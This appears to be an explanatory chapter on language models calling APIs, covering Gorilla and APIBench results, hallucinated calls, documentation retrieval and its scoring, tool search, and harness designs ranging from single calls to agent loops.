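| Claude | 18.81 (65.59) | 6.19 (77.65) | 9.19 (88.46) |
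| GPT-4 | 38.70 (36.55) | 19.80 (37.16) | 18.20 (78.65) |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.38 (18.81) | 16.81 (35.73) | 41.75 (47.88) |
| Gorilla | 59.13 (6.98) | 71.68 (10.95) | 83.79 (5.40) |

Fine-tuning raised LLaMA-7B from no correct calls to the highest score on every hub. In the published version, two other open models, MPT and Falcon, came within a few points of Gorilla on HuggingFace after the same training.

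Fine-tuning reduced hallucinations more than it improved the choice of API. On Torch Hub, only 6.98% of Gorilla's calls were hallucinated, but 33.87% used a real API that was wrong for the task, slightly more than GPT-3.5's 32.79%.

GPT-3.5 hallucinated less than GPT-4 on all three hubs, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may be central to making a model truthful. But they say both models had this training, so on its own it explains little about the difference between them.

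A further test added a condition to each request, such as that an image classifier have at least 80% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. A ResNeXt model with 84.2% accuracy would meet this condition, while MobileNetV2, with 71.88%, would not. The researchers used only the Torch Hub models whose cards reported an accuracy. Gorilla satisfied the condition in 47.88% of cases, compared with 43.66% for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

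This lead is small, since the paper's percentages are consistent with a test of 142 requests, which would mean Gorilla got six more right than either rival. Gorilla also hallucinated more often than GPT-4 in this test, at 19.71% against 15.49%. All the models had to remember the reported accuracy of each API as well as its name, so a low score could reflect poor memory as much as poor reasoning about the condition.

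### Weighing the comparison

The HuggingFace scores come from two different tests. The researchers checked Gorilla's actual calls, but for the other models they checked only whether the domain was right. They did this because APIBench contains only 925 of the models on HuggingFace, so a correct answer could name a real model missing from the database and be marked as a hallucination. The other models scored far lower even though their test seems easier, but some of the domains overlap ("Text Generation" and "Text2Text Generation", for instance), so a reasonable answer could get no credit. The gap between 71.68 and 19.80 therefore doesn't measure how much better Gorilla was at writing calls.

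Gorilla also had an advantage on all three hubs because GPT-4 wrote both its training requests and the test requests, following the same instructions and the same 18 examples. The researchers then divided the pairs of requests and calls, not the APIs, into training and test sets. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.benchmarks.apibench*, an open-source adaptation of the benchmark, has separate files of training and test requests for each hub but only one list of APIs. Each API had ten requests, most of them used for training, so Gorilla had probably practised on nearly every API in the test. Its scores show that it could recall a familiar API from a newly worded request, but not how well it would handle an API it had never seen or the vaguer requests that real users make.

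GPT-4 was at a disadvantage for another reason, which became visible when the researchers gave it three worked examples in the prompt. The published version reports these percentages of correct calls:

| Model | Torch Hub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 54.30 | 19.80 | 18.20 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 75.80 | 26.32 | 77.37 |
| Gorilla, no examples | 75.80 | 58.05 | 83.79 |

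Given three examples, GPT-4 matched Gorilla on Torch Hub and came within about six points of it on TensorFlow Hub, where GPT-4's hallucination rate fell from 78.65% to 11.97%. Three examples cannot teach a model the names of 626 APIs, so GPT-4 must have known many of them already. It probably failed at first in large part because it didn't know what form of answer the researchers wanted, which Gorilla had learned from thousands of examples.

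Some of these figures also conflict with the main results, which the published version repeats. GPT-4's zero-shot score on Torch Hub is 38.70 in the main table and 54.30 in the new one. Gorilla's score rises from 59.13 to 75.80 on Torch Hub but falls from 71.68 to 58.05 on HuggingFace, where its hallucination rate rises from 10.95% to 28.32%. The paper does not explain these differences. GPT-3.5's entry for Torch Hub must be a mistake, since its 73.11% correct calls and 72.58% hallucinated calls add up to more than 100%.

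Gorilla beats GPT-4 on every hub in both tables when neither model has examples or documentation. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a small model a fixed set of APIs, but much weaker evidence that a large model needs fine-tuning to write accurate calls, because three examples closed most of the gap on two of the hubs.

A comparison in the appendix avoids the problem of unequal training. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model with DocPrompting, an earlier method that retrieves documentation for writing code, using the same learning rate and number of passes through the data as for Gorilla. It scored 61.72 on HuggingFace, about ten points below Gorilla's 71.68.

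### From matching a call to running it

The original evaluation did not require Gorilla's calls to run. The researchers had built a system that could execute them but left it out of the paper's scope. The zero-shot test covers only the second of the five steps in the Paris weather request, where the model writes the call. The harness gave Gorilla no schema before the call and no result after it, and Gorilla had no chance to correct a mistake. The published version credits Gorilla with "agency" to interact with users, although its training conversations stop after a single reply and none of the tests involves a longer exchange.

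Patil and colleagues give practical reasons for not running all the generated code. A HuggingFace model may need particular software libraries, compatible versions of several other programs and an expensive graphics processor. For the published version, they checked 100 of Gorilla's outputs by hand. AST matching had marked 78 as correct, and the human check agreed on which were right and which were wrong. When they ran the code, 72 of the 100 worked.

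The researchers attribute the difference of six to problems outside the API call, mostly in the code that Gorilla wrote around it. In one example, Gorilla loaded a suitable model for judging the sentiment of comments but then treated a single number as a list, which crashed the program. AST matching therefore seems reliable for checking whether Gorilla named the right API. The check did not include outputs from GPT-4 or Claude, which had no training in the expected format and may have been harder to parse. A program that runs can also fail the user, for example by judging sentiment in the wrong language.

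*On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* had already introduced a benchmark in 2023 that executes the calls a model writes and, for most tasks, scores the final outcome. The benchmark is called ToolBench but is unrelated to the ToolLLM dataset of the same name. A model can succeed with calls that differ from the reference answer if they achieve the same result. Execution also exposes faults that checking calls against a database would miss, such as a missing library or a service that has shut down.

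Matching and execution work well together. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes an evaluation that first checks a call's function name, parameters and data types, and then runs calls and examines the results. If a task needs several calls, all of them must pass. For web services, the second stage checks that the request is valid and that the response has the right structure. This check would catch an error message from a weather tool, but not a well-formed report for a different city named Paris than the one the user meant.

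An evaluator can also check calls that change something by comparing the system's state before and after. To test a refund tool, for example, the evaluator can set up an imaginary shop, let the model's calls run, and inspect the shop's records. The model may look up the order first or refund it directly, since both routes leave the same records. If it refunds the customer twice, the records will show that too, even though each call was valid and ran without trouble. State-based checks are less useful for tools that only look things up, because correct and mistaken lookups both leave the records unchanged. They also require the evaluator to specify the correct final records, which can be hard when the user's request was ambiguous.

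## What retrieved documentation does to reliability

A model can write a correct call to an API it has never seen if the API's documentation is in its context. The context can't hold documentation for thousands of APIs, so the harness uses a retriever to search for one or more documents for each request. Whether the call is correct then depends on the search as well as the model. One version of Gorilla wrote 91% of its HuggingFace calls correctly when it received the right document, 17% when a keyword search chose the document, and none when it had no document.

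### How a retriever chooses

BM25, a standard keyword search formula, scores a document by the words it shares with the request. Words that few documents contain add more points, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and long documents score lower than short ones with the same matches.

Embedding search is meant to compare texts by meaning. A model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things should get vectors that point in similar directions. Software can compute the document vectors in advance, so when a request arrives, it only has to compute the request's vector and find the closest matches.

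Keyword search, such as BM25, and embedding search fail on different requests. The question "Will I need an umbrella in Paris?" shares only the word "in" with the weather tool's description in the Paris example, "Look up current conditions in one city". Keyword search would find almost no match, but an embedding model can connect umbrellas with the weather. Keyword search works better for requests that contain an unusual exact term, such as a function name.

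In the Gorilla study, the harness took the document that ranked first and added it to the end of the user's request. A shortened prompt looked roughly like this:

```text
Please cut the background out of my photo.
Use this API documentation for reference:
{"functionality": "Semantic segmentation",
 "api_call": "torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'fcn_resnet50', pretrained=True)"}
```

The document includes the finished call, so a model with the right document has little to do except copy.

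Researchers often score retrievers by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which rewards them for putting relevant documents near the top. Suppose a user wants a flight to Paris and the weather there, and the retriever returns these five tools:

| Rank | Tool | Relevant | Credit available, 1 / log₂(rank + 1) | Credit earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `hotel_search` | No | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | `flight_search` | Yes | 0.631 | 0.631 |
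| 3 | `airport_codes` | No | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | `get_weather` | Yes | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| 5 | `currency_rates` | No | 0.387 | 0 |

The ranking has a discounted cumulative gain of 1.062. A perfect ranking, with the two relevant tools in the first two places, would have 1.631. NDCG@5, the score for the first five places, is therefore 1.062 / 1.631 = 0.651, which many papers write as 65.1. NDCG@1 is 0 because the first result, a hotel search, is not relevant.

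If the weather tool fell to sixth, NDCG@5 would drop to 0.387, and a model that received only five documents could no longer do half of the task. A stricter measure, completeness, counts a search as successful only if the results include every tool the request needs.

### Gorilla with and without documents

Patil and colleagues trained one version of Gorilla on requests and answers alone, and another with the correct document added to every training request, which they call retriever-aware training. They tested both versions with no document, with a document chosen by BM25, with one chosen by GPT-Index (a retriever that used an OpenAI model), and with an oracle retriever, which always supplied the correct document. The table gives the percentage of correct calls.

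| Training | Document in the test | Torch Hub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | None | 59.13 | 71.68 | 83.79 |
| | BM25 | 37.63 | 11.28 | 34.30 |
| | GPT-Index | 60.21 | 28.10 | 52.40 |
| | Oracle | 54.83 | 45.58 | 82.91 |
| With correct documents | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | BM25 | 40.32 | 17.04 | 41.89 |
| | GPT-Index | 61.82 | 47.46 | 64.96 |
| | Oracle | 67.20 | 91.26 | 94.16 |

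The first version's drop in accuracy on HuggingFace, from 71.68% to 11.28%, probably has two causes. First, this version had not been trained on prompts with documentation attached, and even the correct document cut its accuracy to 45.58% and led it to hallucinate 52.77% of its calls. Second, some of the retrieved documents were wrong, an effect that is easier to see on TensorFlow Hub. There, the correct document made almost no difference (82.91%, against 83.79% without it), but documents from BM25 reduced accuracy to 34.30%.

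A wrong document is misleading because it looks just like a right one. It contains a real call in the correct format, often for a related task, and the prompt presents it as the reference to use. The model can easily copy the complete name from the document instead of recalling one from training, as it would have to do without the document.

The second version learned to rely on the documentation in its prompt. The correct call was there throughout training, so the model could always copy it. It gained nothing from memorising API names, and its training included no documents that it should have rejected. Without a document, it hallucinated every call on two of the hubs and 99.67% of calls on HuggingFace.

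With BM25, the second version hallucinated only 6.42% of its HuggingFace calls, but 76.55% used a real API that was wrong for the request. The hallucination rate alone therefore makes retrieval look more successful than it was. The scores also allow a rough estimate of how often the search found the right document. If the model succeeded 91.26% of the time with the right document and never with a wrong one, BM25 found the right document for about 19% of the HuggingFace requests and GPT-Index for about 52%.

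The task was unusually hard for BM25 because GPT-4 wrote requests that avoided naming the API, so they lacked many of the words a keyword search needs. A programmer who already has a particular model in mind might well type its name.

The Gorilla paper's text and tables give different figures for HuggingFace, though they match for the other two hubs. According to the text, the correct document improved the first version's accuracy by 0.97%, but the tables show a fall of 26.10 points. Documents found by search lowered accuracy by 47.57% according to the text, but by 60.40 points with BM25 and 43.58 with GPT-Index according to the tables. Training with documents raised accuracy by 23.46% in the text and by 45.68 points in the tables. The tables are more likely to be right, since *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported 44.36 for the first version with the correct HuggingFace document,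 close to the tables' 45.58.

### The same documents with other models

The researchers gave the same documents to models they had not trained. On Torch Hub, this almost erased the differences between them:

| Model | No document | BM25 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.38 | 38.17 | 66.31 |
| GPT-4 | 38.70 | 35.48 | 66.12 |
| Claude | 18.81 | 39.78 | 63.44 |
| Gorilla | 59.13 | 40.32 | 67.20 |
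| LLaMA-7B | 0 | 8.60 | 16.12 |

In the Gorilla row, the first score is for the version trained without documents and the other two are for the version trained with them. Documents retrieved by BM25 raised Claude's score, which had been low without them, and lowered GPT-3.5's, which had been higher. With these documents, the four stronger models scored within five points of each other. LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, still hallucinated 79% of its calls even when given the correct document.

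On TensorFlow Hub, GPT-3.5 scored 95.03 with the correct document, slightly more than Gorilla's 94.16. A capable general model could therefore use the correct document without Gorilla's training.

Retrieval also lowered scores in the test that added a condition, such as a minimum accuracy, to each request. Gorilla fell from 47.88% without retrieval to 30.28% with BM25 and 26.76% with GPT-Index, and GPT-3.5 fell to about 33% with either retriever. Meeting such a condition requires choosing between several classifiers, but the harness supplied documentation for only one. With the oracle, which supplied the correct documentation, Gorilla reached 67.60% and GPT-3.5 69.01%, because the researchers had in effect already made the choice.

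Patil and colleagues conclude that training with documents is better if a good retriever is available, and that training without them may be preferable if not.

### The changed-documentation demonstration

According to the abstract of the Gorilla paper, the model has "a strong capability to adapt to test-time document changes". This would be valuable because developers often change their APIs faster than anyone can retrain a model. The paper supports the claim with one example, a request to remove the background from an image.

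Given the original document, Gorilla wrote a call that loaded `fcn_resnet50` from the repository `pytorch/vision`. When the researchers edited the document to name a larger network, `fcn_resnet101`, Gorilla's call changed to match. In a second edit, they replaced the repository with one belonging to NVIDIA, and Gorilla's call used the new repository.

This shows that the model could follow the document even when it differed from what the model had learned in training. The researchers did not measure accuracy across a set of changed documents or test harder changes, such as a new required argument or an old document left in the index beside its replacement. The demonstration also doesn't show whether the model adapted to the change or would copy from any document it was given. Gorilla may have followed the changed repository name for the same reason that it followed the wrong documents from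 BM25.

### ToolLLM's trained retriever

Qin and colleagues worked with 16,464 web APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. ChatGPT wrote instructions for small samples of these APIs and listed which ones each instruction needed, giving nearly 200,000 examples. They used these examples to train a retriever, an embedding model based on BERT, which is a small language model that processes text but does not generate it. Training moved each instruction's vector closer to those of the APIs it needed and further from those of a few others.

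| Retriever | Average NDCG@1 | Average NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.5 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Trained retriever | 78.0 | 84.9 |

ChatGPT wrote the training and test instructions in the same way, so the retriever was tested on the same style of request it was trained on. Retrieval was least accurate for instructions that needed several tools from one category, with an NDCG@5 of 77.9, compared with 89.7 for those that needed a single tool.

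The researchers then connected the retriever to ToolLLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned to make chains of API calls. In their main tests, they gave the model the APIs that ChatGPT had received when it wrote each instruction. When they gave it the retriever's top five APIs instead, the average pass rate (the share of instructions that a ChatGPT-based judge considered completed) rose from 66.7% to 67.3%.

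A search could beat the supplied set of APIs, which was treated as correct, because that set was just a sample around which ChatGPT had invented an instruction. Nobody had checked whether RapidAPI offered better ones. Qin and colleagues attribute the result to the retriever finding similar APIs with better functions. Their judge could accept these because it looked at whether the model completed the instruction and had no fixed list of correct calls.

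Retrieved APIs did as well as the supplied set on average, but they raised the pass rate in three of the six test groups and lowered it in the other three. The biggest rise, from 57.0% to 64.0%, was on new instructions for single tools that the model knew from training. The biggest fall, from 77.0% to 68.5%, was on instructions that combined tools from categories absent from training, so the retriever was least dependable with unfamiliar tools.

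*Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the idea that a supplied set is only one of several good answers. In one example, a user wants a list of historical events for a certain date. Five tools in the collection can provide it, but the benchmark counts only one as correct. The researchers had language models read the documentation and look for such equivalents across 7,360 requests. They found at least one alternative for 67.9% of the individual steps.

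Counting these alternatives as correct raised the NDCG@10 of eight general retrievers by five to seven points on average. Some rise was inevitable because each retriever now received its best score against a longer list of answers. The advantage of specially trained retrievers over general ones also shrank by 30% to 47%, which is more informative. The trained retrievers had evidently learned, in part, which of several equivalent tools the benchmark labeled as correct.

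### ToolLLaMA against Gorilla

Qin and colleagues also tested ToolLLaMA on APIBench, Gorilla's own benchmark, although it had not trained on any of the benchmark's APIs. They report these percentages of correct calls, using the same AST matching as the Gorilla paper:

| Model | Document | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | Its own retriever | 16.77 | 51.16 | 40.59 |
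| Gorilla, trained with documents | BM25 | 15.71 | 50.00 | 41.90 |
| ToolLLaMA | Oracle | 88.80 | 85.88 | 88.62 |
| Gorilla, trained with documents | Oracle | 89.27 | 93.01 | 94.16 |

The first two rows compare different models with different retrievers, so they can't show which model is better. The oracle rows are a fairer comparison, although ToolLLaMA started from LLaMA-2, a newer base model than Gorilla's. In those rows, Gorilla leads on all three hubs, by half a point to about seven points. ToolLLaMA still scored 86% to 89% on unfamiliar APIs, which suggests that a correct document can replace most of the training on particular APIs.

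The retriever did not generalize nearly as well. By the same rough estimate as before, it found the right HuggingFace document for about 19% of requests, about the same as BM25. Its high scores on RapidAPI must have come largely from training on that collection.

Patil and colleagues report a score of 67.20 for Gorilla on Torch Hub with the oracle retriever, while Qin and colleagues report 93.01. These scores are consistent with 125 and 173 correct calls out of 186 requests. Neither paper explains the difference. The lower score is suspicious because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude also failed on about a third of the Torch Hub requests when given the correct document, though their results differed considerably on the other hubs. A fault in the Torch Hub answers or in how Patil and colleagues checked them would explain this better than four models making about the same number of mistakes.

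### Searching tens of thousands of tools

A retriever's results on one collection of APIs are weak evidence of how it will do on another. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 30 datasets into ToolRet, a benchmark with 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools. The best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, had an NDCG@10 of 33.83, compared with 22.32 for BM25. NV-Embed-v1's top ten results included every necessary tool for only 32% of requests.

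One reason for the low scores is that people describe their goals in different words from those the documentation uses for a tool's functions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording between requests and correct tools was 0.06, compared with 0.27 on a standard collection of search tasks. NV-Embed-v1's score rose to 42.71 when the researchers added a sentence about the kind of tool to look for. But GPT-4o had written these sentences to describe the features of the correct tools, so a real system could not count on equally good hints.

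Shi and colleagues then replaced the supplied APIs in ToolLLM's benchmark with retrieved ones, as Qin and colleagues had done, and got the opposite result. With a general-purpose retriever, GPT-3.5's pass rate on single-tool tasks fell by 11.4 points to 50.6%. Qin and colleagues had trained their retriever on the benchmark's own APIs. When Shi and colleagues trained retrievers on more than 200,000 examples of tool search, pass rates recovered by 10% to 20%.

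Retrievers have since improved, but they still often miss some of the tools a request needs. Zhu and colleagues tested retrievers on the same requests as ToolRet, with fuller documentation. On web APIs, the best specially trained retriever placed a complete set of tools in its top ten for 41.8% of requests, even when equivalent tools counted as correct.

Methods that learn from examples have particular trouble with new tools. In *Chain-of-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model chose among 1,836 tools by comparing vectors computed from their descriptions. It picked the right tool for 35.1% of questions when the tool had appeared in training and 10.4% when it had not. An earlier method that learned a special token for each tool scored 23.8% for tools seen in training and zero for new ones. A description thus makes it possible to choose a new tool, though the model usually chose wrong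 in this test.

### Writing documentation for models

Sometimes it is easier to improve the documents than the search. *Toollery* (2026) describes a library of about 79,000 tools and skills whose full documentation would take about 43 million tokens. With raw specifications, BM25 ranked a correct entry first for 55.3% of requests. Adding a written manual to each specification gave BM25 better text to match and raised the figure to 92.0%.

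Much real documentation is poor. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined tool descriptions on MCP servers and found that 73% had repeated tool names. Thousands explained parameters incorrectly or left out what the tool returns. The study then introduced such faults to test their effect on models. Faults in explaining what a tool does affected tool selection most (11.6%), followed by inaccuracies (8.8%).

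The wording of a tool's description also affects how often models call the tool, in ways that have little to do with its quality. In one set of tests in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called a tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of cases, depending on which of three descriptions it received. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that models chose a tool more often when its description included usage examples. Qwen2.5-7B correctly used the version with examples in 46.7% of cases and the original in 29.3%. The gap was smaller for GPT-4.1, at 47.3% against 41.9%. A developer could therefore get models to call a tool more often without improving it.

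Small models may be sensitive to names as well. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly among similar tools 65.7% of the time after the researchers renamed the tools to suit the model, and 45.3% after the model had rewritten their descriptions. Other models benefited more from new descriptions.

Once a model has chosen an API, it needs details that a summary may leave out. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested this with 622 programming tasks that each required a call to one of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They gave StarCoder2-3B, a small model for code, different parts of the correct document:

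| Part of the document | Average tokens | Valid calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.80 |
| API name | 36 | 52.73 |
| Description | 79 | 53.22 |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.82 |
| Everything | 685 | 88.75 |

A list of the required and optional arguments produced nearly all of the improvement. The full document added about two more points but used thirteen times as many tokens.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, seem to contradict this, but their main tests heavily favoured code examples. They tested models on four less common Python libraries and found that examples mattered most. Without them, the pass rates of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 66–82% to 22–39%, while removing the parameter lists did no harm. The researchers had made each task by removing a line from a code example, and the complete example was still in the documentation.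 Deleting the parameter list also left the function's signature in place, so the model could still see the argument names.

Another test in the same study used examples that differed from the task. The documents still helped, but four of the five models now did better when the researchers deleted the example. The pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 66.2% to 78.2%. The models had often copied the example without adjusting it for the differences in the task.

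Several varied examples might reduce this problem. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a support-ticket tool whose schema requires the due date to be text but doesn't specify the format. Three sample calls, ranging from a critical fault with full contact details to a request with only a title, show the date format and which optional fields belong together. In Anthropic's internal tests, such examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%.

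### Letting the model search

In the systems above, the harness usually searches once, using the user's words, before the model does anything. The model can also do the searching, as in Anthropic's tool search. The context starts with a search tool and perhaps a few of the most common tools, and the developer marks the rest as deferred. If Claude needs to work with GitHub, it searches for "github", and the service adds the full definitions of the matching tools to the context. The search can use BM25 or text patterns, and developers can substitute embeddings.

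One purpose of retrieving tool documentation is to save space in the context window. In Anthropic's example, the 58 tools from five ordinary MCP servers use about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything. In a larger setup, tool search reduced the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, though its totals work out to 89%.

Tool search also improved accuracy in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries. Claude Opus 4 rose from 49% to 74%, and the newer Opus 4.5 rose from 79.5% to 88.1%. The definitions that search kept out of the context accurately described real tools, so irrelevant documentation can evidently do harm even when it is correct. Opus 4.5 handled it much better, and with every definition loaded it still scored higher than Opus 4 did with search.

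Searching for a tool adds a step and can fail to find the right one. Anthropic recommends tool search for libraries of ten or more tools and sees less benefit for smaller ones. It also warns that a tool called `query_db_orders`, with the description "Execute order query", will be harder to find than one whose description mentions customers, dates and shipping.

Fei, Zheng and Feng (2025), in *MCP-Zero*, have the model describe the tool it lacks, which they call "active" discovery. To debug a file, for example, the model might first write this:

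```text
server: file system on the user's computer
tool: read the contents of a source file
```

Software compares the first line with descriptions of MCP servers and the second with the tools on the most promising servers. It then combines the two similarities:

```text
score = (server similarity × tool similarity) × the larger of the two
```

Similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384, while two similarities of 0.7 give 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The formula favours a candidate that matches very well on one line over one that matches fairly well on both. After reading the file, the model can request a tool to edit it and then one to run it. It can also reword a request that returned the wrong tool.

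The researchers tested the method on API-Bank, a set of conversations with 48 tools that aren't grouped into servers. The table shows how often each model got the right tool in single-turn conversations.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools in the context | 69.23 | 94.71 | 94.23 | 6,308 |
| Model requests a tool | 95.19 | 95.19 | 96.63 | 111 |

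Searching with the user's own words found the right tool only 71.63% of the time. Queries that the models wrote worked much better, probably because a model can restate a vague request in the language of documentation. This addresses the mismatch in wording that Shi and colleagues measured.

The gain in accuracy depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did poorly with the full list of tools and improved greatly with retrieval, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed. When the researchers offered only tools from the relevant field, Claude did better with all of them in its context, scoring 100% in longer conversations, compared with 91.40% when it had to request them. Token use fell greatly in every case.

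A model can use the same approach to recover from a failed call. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), an agent with access to 1,897 tools describes a missing capability by its goal, available inputs, required output and field. If a call fails because an input is missing, the agent can look for a tool that provides it and then try again. A single search at the start would not allow this, because the agent learns of the missing input only when the call fails.

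### When documentation helps

Documentation is most useful for APIs that the model does not know well. Jain and colleagues called a cloud API rare if it appeared no more than ten times in a large public collection of code, and common if it appeared more than a hundred times. For each task, they gave GPT-4o one document from a retriever that they had set to be right half of the time. The table gives the percentage of valid calls.

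| Use of documents | Common APIs | Rare APIs | All APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.66 | 38.58 | 66.40 |
| Always | 54.63 | 47.94 | 51.45 |
| Only when the model seems unsure | 94.15 | 55.43 | 74.60 |

GPT-4o used the common APIs almost perfectly without documentation, but it got many of those answers wrong when given a document about something else. The accuracy a retriever needs therefore depends on how well the model performs without it. With StarCoder2-3B, even poor retrievers improved results on rare APIs, but retrieval made results on common APIs worse unless it returned the right document more than 80% of the time.

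Chen and colleagues also found that documentation for similar APIs can mislead a model. GPT-4o-mini solved 27.6% of tasks with the Ibis library without documentation, 62.7% with BM25's top five documents and 85.2% with only the correct document. In some of the failures with BM25, it had missed the right document. In most of the others, the right document was among the five but the model chose a similar API, such as `ends_with` instead of `starts_with`.

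Documentation also has to be current. Chen and colleagues put wrong API names into code examples by adding the prefix `func_`. This resembles what happens when developers rename a function without updating its documentation, though the study did not test real updates. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate fell by 37% in relative terms on the four less common libraries. It fell by 1% on Pandas, a very popular library, presumably because the model had already learned the correct names. Outdated documentation is therefore most harmful for less common APIs, where models depend more on documentation.

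Training can make a model less likely to be misled by retrieved documents. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on Gorilla, mixed unhelpful documents into the training examples and taught the model to quote the relevant passage from the right one. This corrects the weakness of a training set where every document was right. The method improved results on Gorilla's datasets and on medical and general questions.

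A harness can also withhold documents that a model doesn't need, which is how Jain and colleagues obtained the last row of their table. The model first drafts a call without documentation. The harness fetches a document only if the API in the draft does not exist, or if the model gave any part of the API's name a probability below 0.8. For GPT-4o, this meant fetching documents for 3% of the tasks with common APIs and 51% of those with rare ones. The retriever searches using the draft, which contains the model's guess at the API's name, instead of the user's description. This method adds a delay because the model has to write the call again whenever the harness fetches a document.

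## Single calls, fixed workflows and loops

Most of the tests so far grade one call at a time, but many requests need several calls, and the result of one often determines the next. Suppose a user in London asks an assistant to find a flight to Lisbon on 12 March for under £150 and put it in the calendar. The assistant has two tools, `search_flights` and `add_event`. It can't fill in the calendar entry until the search returns a departure time.

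A developer can arrange this in at least four ways. The harness may allow a single call, a programmer may fix the steps in a workflow, the model may choose each step in a loop, or the model may write a program that makes all the calls. Ordinary software executes the calls in every case, but the decisions fall to different parties:

| | One call | Fixed workflow | Loop | Program written by the model |
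|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts each call | The model | The programmer's code | The model | The model's program |
| Who sees the result | The user | The programmer's code | The model | The program, and the model if the program prints it |
| Who picks the next step | The user | The programmer, in advance | The model, after each result | The model, in advance |
| Who decides to stop | The harness, after one call | The programmer, in advance | The model, or the harness at a limit | The model, in advance |
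| Who deals with an error | The user | The programmer, in advance | The model, after reading the message | The model, in advance, or the program crashes |

### One call

```python
call = model(request, tools)   # search_flights("LHR", "LIS", "2027-03-12")
show_user(run(call))
```

The user gets a list of flights from Heathrow and has to choose one and add it to the calendar. If the search fails because the model wrote the wrong airport code, the user sees the error and has to ask again. The harness could run the model once more to turn the result into a sentence, as in the Paris example, but the model could not add the event without a second call. If it wrote both calls in its first output, it would have to invent the flight's time. Toolformer had the same restriction because it was limited to one call per input.

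### A fixed workflow

```python
trip = model("Extract the airports, date and price limit.", request)
flights = search_flights(trip.origin, trip.destination, trip.date)
cheap = [f for f in flights if f.price < trip.limit]
if not cheap:
    stop("No flight under the limit.")
best = min(cheap, key=lambda f: f.price)
title = model("Write a short calendar title for this flight.", best)
add_event(title, best.departs, best.arrives)
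```

Here the model runs twice, first to extract the details and then to write a title, but it never chooses a tool. Code compares the prices, so the model can't get the comparison wrong. If the flight service times out, the code does whatever the programmer wrote for that case, such as waiting and retrying. If Heathrow has nothing under £150, the workflow stops, even if Stansted has a flight for £94, because the programmer wrote no step for trying other airports.

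A survey by Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) compares two software repair systems. Agentless, a workflow, prompts a model to identify files that might contain a bug, then to find the relevant parts of those files, and then to propose several fixes. OpenHands, an agent, gives the model a terminal and a code interpreter and lets it explore the software in any order. Lin and colleagues consider workflows more predictable and cheaper when the steps to a solution are known, and agents better when developers can't anticipate every situation.

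### The loop

```python
context = [instructions, tools, request]
for step in range(10):
    reply = model(context)
    context.append(reply)
    if reply.call is None:
        return reply.text              # the model has stopped
    context.append(run(reply.call))    # a result or an error message
return "Step limit reached."
```

This code doesn't mention flights or calendars, and it would work just as well with other tools. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, control robots with a very similar loop, which they describe as the one that drives coding agents. The flight request might go like this:

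| Step | The model's reasoning | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start with Heathrow. | `search_flights("LHR", "LIS", "2027-03-12")` | Cheapest flight is £182 |
| 2 | Too expensive. Try Stansted. | `search_flights("STN", "LIS", "2027-03-12")` | £94, 07:15 to 10:00 |
| 3 | Add this one. | `add_event("Flight to Lisbon", "07:15", "10:00")` | Error: the date is missing |
| 4 | Include the date. | `add_event("Flight to Lisbon", "2027-03-12 07:15", "2027-03-12 10:00")` | Event created |
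| 5 | Tell the user. | None | |

The model switched to Stansted after getting the price from Heathrow and corrected the calendar entry after getting the error message, so no programmer had to foresee either problem.

Formally, the model's action at step t depends on the request and on all earlier actions and results:

```text
aₜ ~ π( · | x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁ )
```

Here x is the request, together with the instructions and tool schemas. Each a is an action, and each o is the result (or observation) it returned. The policy π gives the probability of each possible next action, and ~ means that the model draws its action from these probabilities. At step 2 of the example, a₁ is the Heathrow search and o₁ is the price of £182.

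The model needs this history because it cannot see the calendar or the airline's database directly. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) explains that a decision-maker that cannot observe the full state of its environment has to rely on its observations and previous actions. If the harness deleted the record of step 4, the model might add the flight to the calendar again.

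The other three arrangements can be written in the same notation:

```text
One call:   a₁ ~ π( · | x ), then stop
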